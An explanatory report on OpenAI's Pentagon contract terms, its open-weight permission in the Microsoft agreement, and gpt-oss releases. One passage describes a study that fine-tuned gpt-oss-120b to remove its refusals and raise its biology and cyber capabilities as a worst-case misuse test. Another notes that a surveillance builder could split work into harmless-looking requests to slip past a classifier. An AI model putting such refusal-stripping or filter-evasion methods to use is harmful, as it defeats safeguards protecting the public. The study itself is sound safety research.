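- The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), need a new agreement before they can use the service.

The NSA would easily have met any definition of a national-security customer, so the exception in Microsoft's contract would have allowed OpenAI to serve it on Amazon's cloud. But OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon did not allow this. The CIA is not part of the Pentagon, so its access would depend on the AWS contract or on a separate agreement with OpenAI.

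OpenAI wrote that this arrangement would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated high-stakes decisions. That may be difficult on another company's cloud. AWS (2026) advertises the models in GovCloud as having "Zero Operator Access", a design meant to keep the service's operators from reaching customers' data. A classifier can still run inside such a system and block requests automatically. But someone building a surveillance tool could split the job into many harmless-looking requests, and a person might have to read the logs to notice. Cleared OpenAI staff could read the logs only if the Pentagon and the cloud provider gave them access, and OpenAI did not say whether they would have it.

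The main criticism of the terms is that they leave too much to the government. The contract allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Anthropic had argued that the contracts it saw from the Pentagon would not uphold limits like these. OpenAI replied that its contract applied the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, and that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. It also said that fully autonomous weapons would need edge deployment, which cloud-only hosting ruled out.

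The reply about weapons is only partly convincing. Cloud hosting rules out a weapon that carries the model on board and keeps working without a connection, but a connected drone could still take instructions from a model in a data centre. Protection would then have to come from the contract's wording and OpenAI's filters, so OpenAI's control of the filters matters more than where the model runs.

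The Pentagon wanted models that refused less often. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document, obtained through a lawsuit, in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates". The document was part of an expansion of OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract. The parties signed the expansion on 6 February, three weeks before the classified agreement. OpenAI said the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the final contract left it out. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The freedom-of-information request covered only final contracts, and none of the released files was labelled a draft, so it remains unclear which version the parties signed.

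## Permission to release open-weight models

OpenAI released two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. Almost three months later, the joint summary of the October 2025 agreement listed as a change that OpenAI was "now able to release open weight models that meet requisite capability criteria". OpenAI had already done what the agreement permitted, so it is unclear what the permission added.

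The larger model has 117 billion parameters and the smaller has 21 billion, according to OpenAI. They use only about 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion of these at a time, respectively, which reduces the computation needed to run them. The larger fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller needs only 16 GB, which many laptops have (OpenAI's model card). OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes them as the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

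AWS offered both models from the day of their release, according to its *Amazon Bedrock now provides simplified access to OpenAI open weight models* (2025). They were the first OpenAI models available there. Bort (2025), in *For the first time, OpenAI models are available on AWS*, described the launch as a partnership and noted that Amazon had not just taken the published files. AWSInsider's *AWS Jumps on OpenAI's gpt-oss Open-Weight AI Model Bandwagon* (2025) reports that Microsoft and Google also offered the models on their clouds within days.

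### Why open weights conflict with exclusive rights

OpenAI published the models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change, redistribute and sell them. Microsoft's licence to a model could not stay exclusive in any useful sense once OpenAI gave everyone those rights.

The conflict with exclusive hosting is less direct because Microsoft's right covered OpenAI's API, while a customer who uses gpt-oss on Bedrock sends requests to Amazon's API. OpenAI does not offer the models through its own API. GeekWire explained at the time that the Apache licence put the models outside Azure's exclusivity. Amazon could therefore sell access to an OpenAI model without OpenAI breaking the rule, although a customer might notice little difference.

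OpenAI also cannot undo a release. If Microsoft had objected a week later, OpenAI could have taken the files down, but the licence does not let it withdraw the rights of people who already had copies, so Amazon could have kept serving the models.

OpenAI also loses most of its oversight of how people use these models. According to its help page, OpenAI does not receive the data that people send to models they host themselves. It has a usage policy for gpt-oss but cannot see whether users follow it. OpenAI's Pentagon agreement allows only cloud deployment, but a contractor could run gpt-oss-20b on a drone's onboard computer without any of OpenAI's filters.

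### What "now able to release" added

Neither company has said publicly whether OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to release gpt-oss in August, and no news report seems to settle it. In July 2025, while the companies were renegotiating their contract, Warren (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s open language model is imminent* that OpenAI planned to launch an open-weight model with providers other than Azure. Warren thought this could further divide the companies, but Microsoft joined the launch and promoted gpt-oss on Azure and for Windows computers in *OpenAI’s open‑source model*. This shows that Microsoft accepted the release, but not that it could have stopped it.

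Older releases are some evidence that Microsoft's earlier licence did not bar all open-weight releases. After Microsoft obtained the licence, OpenAI published the weights of CLIP, which matches images with text, in 2021 and of Whisper, a speech-recognition model, in 2022. Either the licence never covered every model, or Microsoft did not object to OpenAI giving away models that competed with little Microsoft sold. A general-purpose language model is different because it can replace some paid use of OpenAI's API.

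The word "now", however, suggests that the right was new, because elsewhere in the same list it introduces rights that the companies had apparently lacked, such as OpenAI's right to give national-security customers API access on any cloud. Gartner's *The Next Chapter of Microsoft—OpenAI* (2025) calls the open-weight term a "permission". A news report, *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, describes the agreement as codifying OpenAI's ability to release models like gpt-oss, which suggests that it put an existing practice into writing. Both descriptions could be paraphrases of the summary.

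The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had needed Microsoft's agreement to release a model like gpt-oss, or was unsure whether it did, and that the October terms gave it standing permission. OpenAI would then no longer have had to negotiate each release. But if it had already been free to publish any weights, the October terms left it worse off, because they added a condition.

In February 2026, after more Apache-licensed releases, Microsoft and OpenAI still described Microsoft's licence as exclusive across OpenAI's models and products. They evidently treated open-weight models as an exception to it.

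### What the capability criteria might be

The companies did not publish the capability criteria or say who set them. They also did not say who would check a model against them, although they had provided for an expert panel to verify AGI. Microsoft may have had nearly a veto if it did the checking, but the condition might have restricted OpenAI very little if OpenAI checked its own models.

If the permission sets a ceiling to protect Microsoft's commercial rights, OpenAI could publish only models well below its best. Microsoft had a strong reason to want that limit. If OpenAI had published the weights of its leading model in November 2025, Amazon could have started selling access to it almost immediately. Azure's exclusivity would have been worth little for that model, and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would not have made up for the loss, because Amazon would have owed OpenAI nothing.

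OpenAI's behaviour is consistent with a capability ceiling. At launch, it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini and o3-mini, two of its smaller hosted models, and Fortune (2025) reported that it kept its most valuable intellectual property closed. But OpenAI makes its money by selling access to its best models, so it would probably have kept them closed even without a contract. The wording also fits a ceiling poorly, since a model normally "meets" a standard by reaching it, not by staying below it. When the companies wanted to limit the size of models that Microsoft might build with OpenAI's technology before AGI, they wrote "compute thresholds".

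**A safety limit on dangerous capabilities.** OpenAI already assesses its models under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks, which sets "High" and "Critical" levels of capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A similar limit makes particular sense for open weights because a release is permanent. The October agreement also attached "appropriate safety guardrails" to Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI. That term shows that the companies considered safety elsewhere in the agreement, but it is also evidence against this reading, because they left the word "safety" out of the open-weight clause.

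The criteria may have been **a minimum standard of quality**. This is the most natural reading of "meet", and TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* paraphrased them as "capability standards", though it gave no further evidence. But it is hard to see why Microsoft would have cared about quality, since a weak free model would hardly threaten Azure and any embarrassment would fall mostly on OpenAI. OpenAI's later releases also included some very small models that would fail a general test of ability. These could still have been allowed if the criteria measured each model against its own task, or if the clause applied only to general-purpose models.

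Although a ceiling fits Microsoft's interests best, the wording best fits a minimum standard. The criteria could also combine several of these ideas, for example by setting a range. The public evidence is not enough to distinguish a commercial ceiling from a safety limit, because both would stop OpenAI from publishing its strongest models and OpenAI has not tried to publish them.

### OpenAI's own test of worst-case misuse

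In August 2025, before the agreement, OpenAI published one test of whether an open-weight model was safe to release. Neither company has connected the test with the contract's criteria.

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The common practice of testing whether an open-weight model refuses such requests misses this risk. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore acted as attackers, further training a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

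They first removed almost all of the model's refusals without noticeably reducing its capabilities. They then compared the specially trained versions with other companies' open-weight models and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the "High" level. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

- **Biology:** Training improved the scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. It beat o3 on one of four internal tests, by a single point, and did worse on the other three. On outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio it scored about the same as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points above the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.
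- **Cybersecurity:** Training made little difference, and no version matched o3 overall. In the simulated networks, which require a long series of steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models but would not significantly advance them. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and found that even the specially trained model did not reach "High" in either area.

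This was a much better test than counting refusals, but it used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. The comparison with other open-weight models, however, probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available, because those models did not receive the same training.

A larger problem is the use of existing open models as a baseline. If each developer releases a model only slightly stronger than the last open one, every release looks harmless, but the small increases could add up to a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues raised this problem themselves and argued that developers should also consider absolute risk. They warned that even small open models might reach "High" if progress continued at a similar pace.

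### Open-weight releases since the agreement

OpenAI used the permission, or at least acted consistently with it, the day after the companies announced the agreement. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented two models that sort content according to a developer's written policy. A gaming forum, for example, could use them to label posts that break its rules on cheating. OpenAI made these models by training the gpt-oss models further, so they almost certainly met the agreement's criteria if gpt-oss did.

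The known releases between the agreement and December 2026 are these:

| Release | Date | Parameters | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and -20b | 29 October 2025 | 117 billion and 21 billion | Sorting content under a developer's policy |
| circuit-sparsity | By April 2026 | 0.4 billion | Research |
| Privacy Filter | 22 April 2026 | 1.5 billion | Finding and masking personal information |

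OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter five days before the April 2026 amendment. The model labels names, addresses, account numbers and similar details so that software can mask them, but it does not write text. OpenAI reports a score of 96% on a standard test of this task, on a measure that combines how many details the model finds with how often it is right. It is small enough for a hospital, for example, to mask patients' details on its own computers before sending a document elsewhere. OpenAI uses a specially trained version in its own work, which it did not publish.

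OpenAI seems to have released no new general-purpose open-weight language model since gpt-oss. All the releases it listed from July to early November 2026 were hosted models or services. Its help page on open-weight models covers only gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard, but the page omits Privacy Filter, so it is incomplete and another small release is possible.

The gap between OpenAI's open-weight and hosted models has therefore grown. At release, the larger gpt-oss model performed about as well as the hosted o4-mini on general tests. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards, but it could not rely on them if other people held the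 weights. Either a sensible safety limit or a commercial ceiling would rule out publishing the weights of a model like Astra.

The older models remain popular. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open models, found in April that adoption of gpt-oss-120b was roughly 17 to 20 times the report's target for models of that size. OpenAI's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face showed about 7.4 million downloads of gpt-oss-20b and 4.3 million of gpt-oss-120b that month. Downloads are a rough measure, since one user can download a model many times, but they suggest that Microsoft had a real commercial interest in the models OpenAI gave away.

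OpenAI and Microsoft did not mention the capability criteria when they announced the April 2026 amendment, so it is not public whether the criteria still apply. An amendment normally leaves in place whatever it does not change, but the announcement was a summary and may have omitted a change. If the criteria had a commercial purpose, they lost much of it once Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive and other clouds could sell OpenAI's best models. Microsoft would still have had some reason to keep them, because it receives a share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030 and free models may replace paid ones. If the criteria were meant as a safety limit, the amendment would not have made them less useful.
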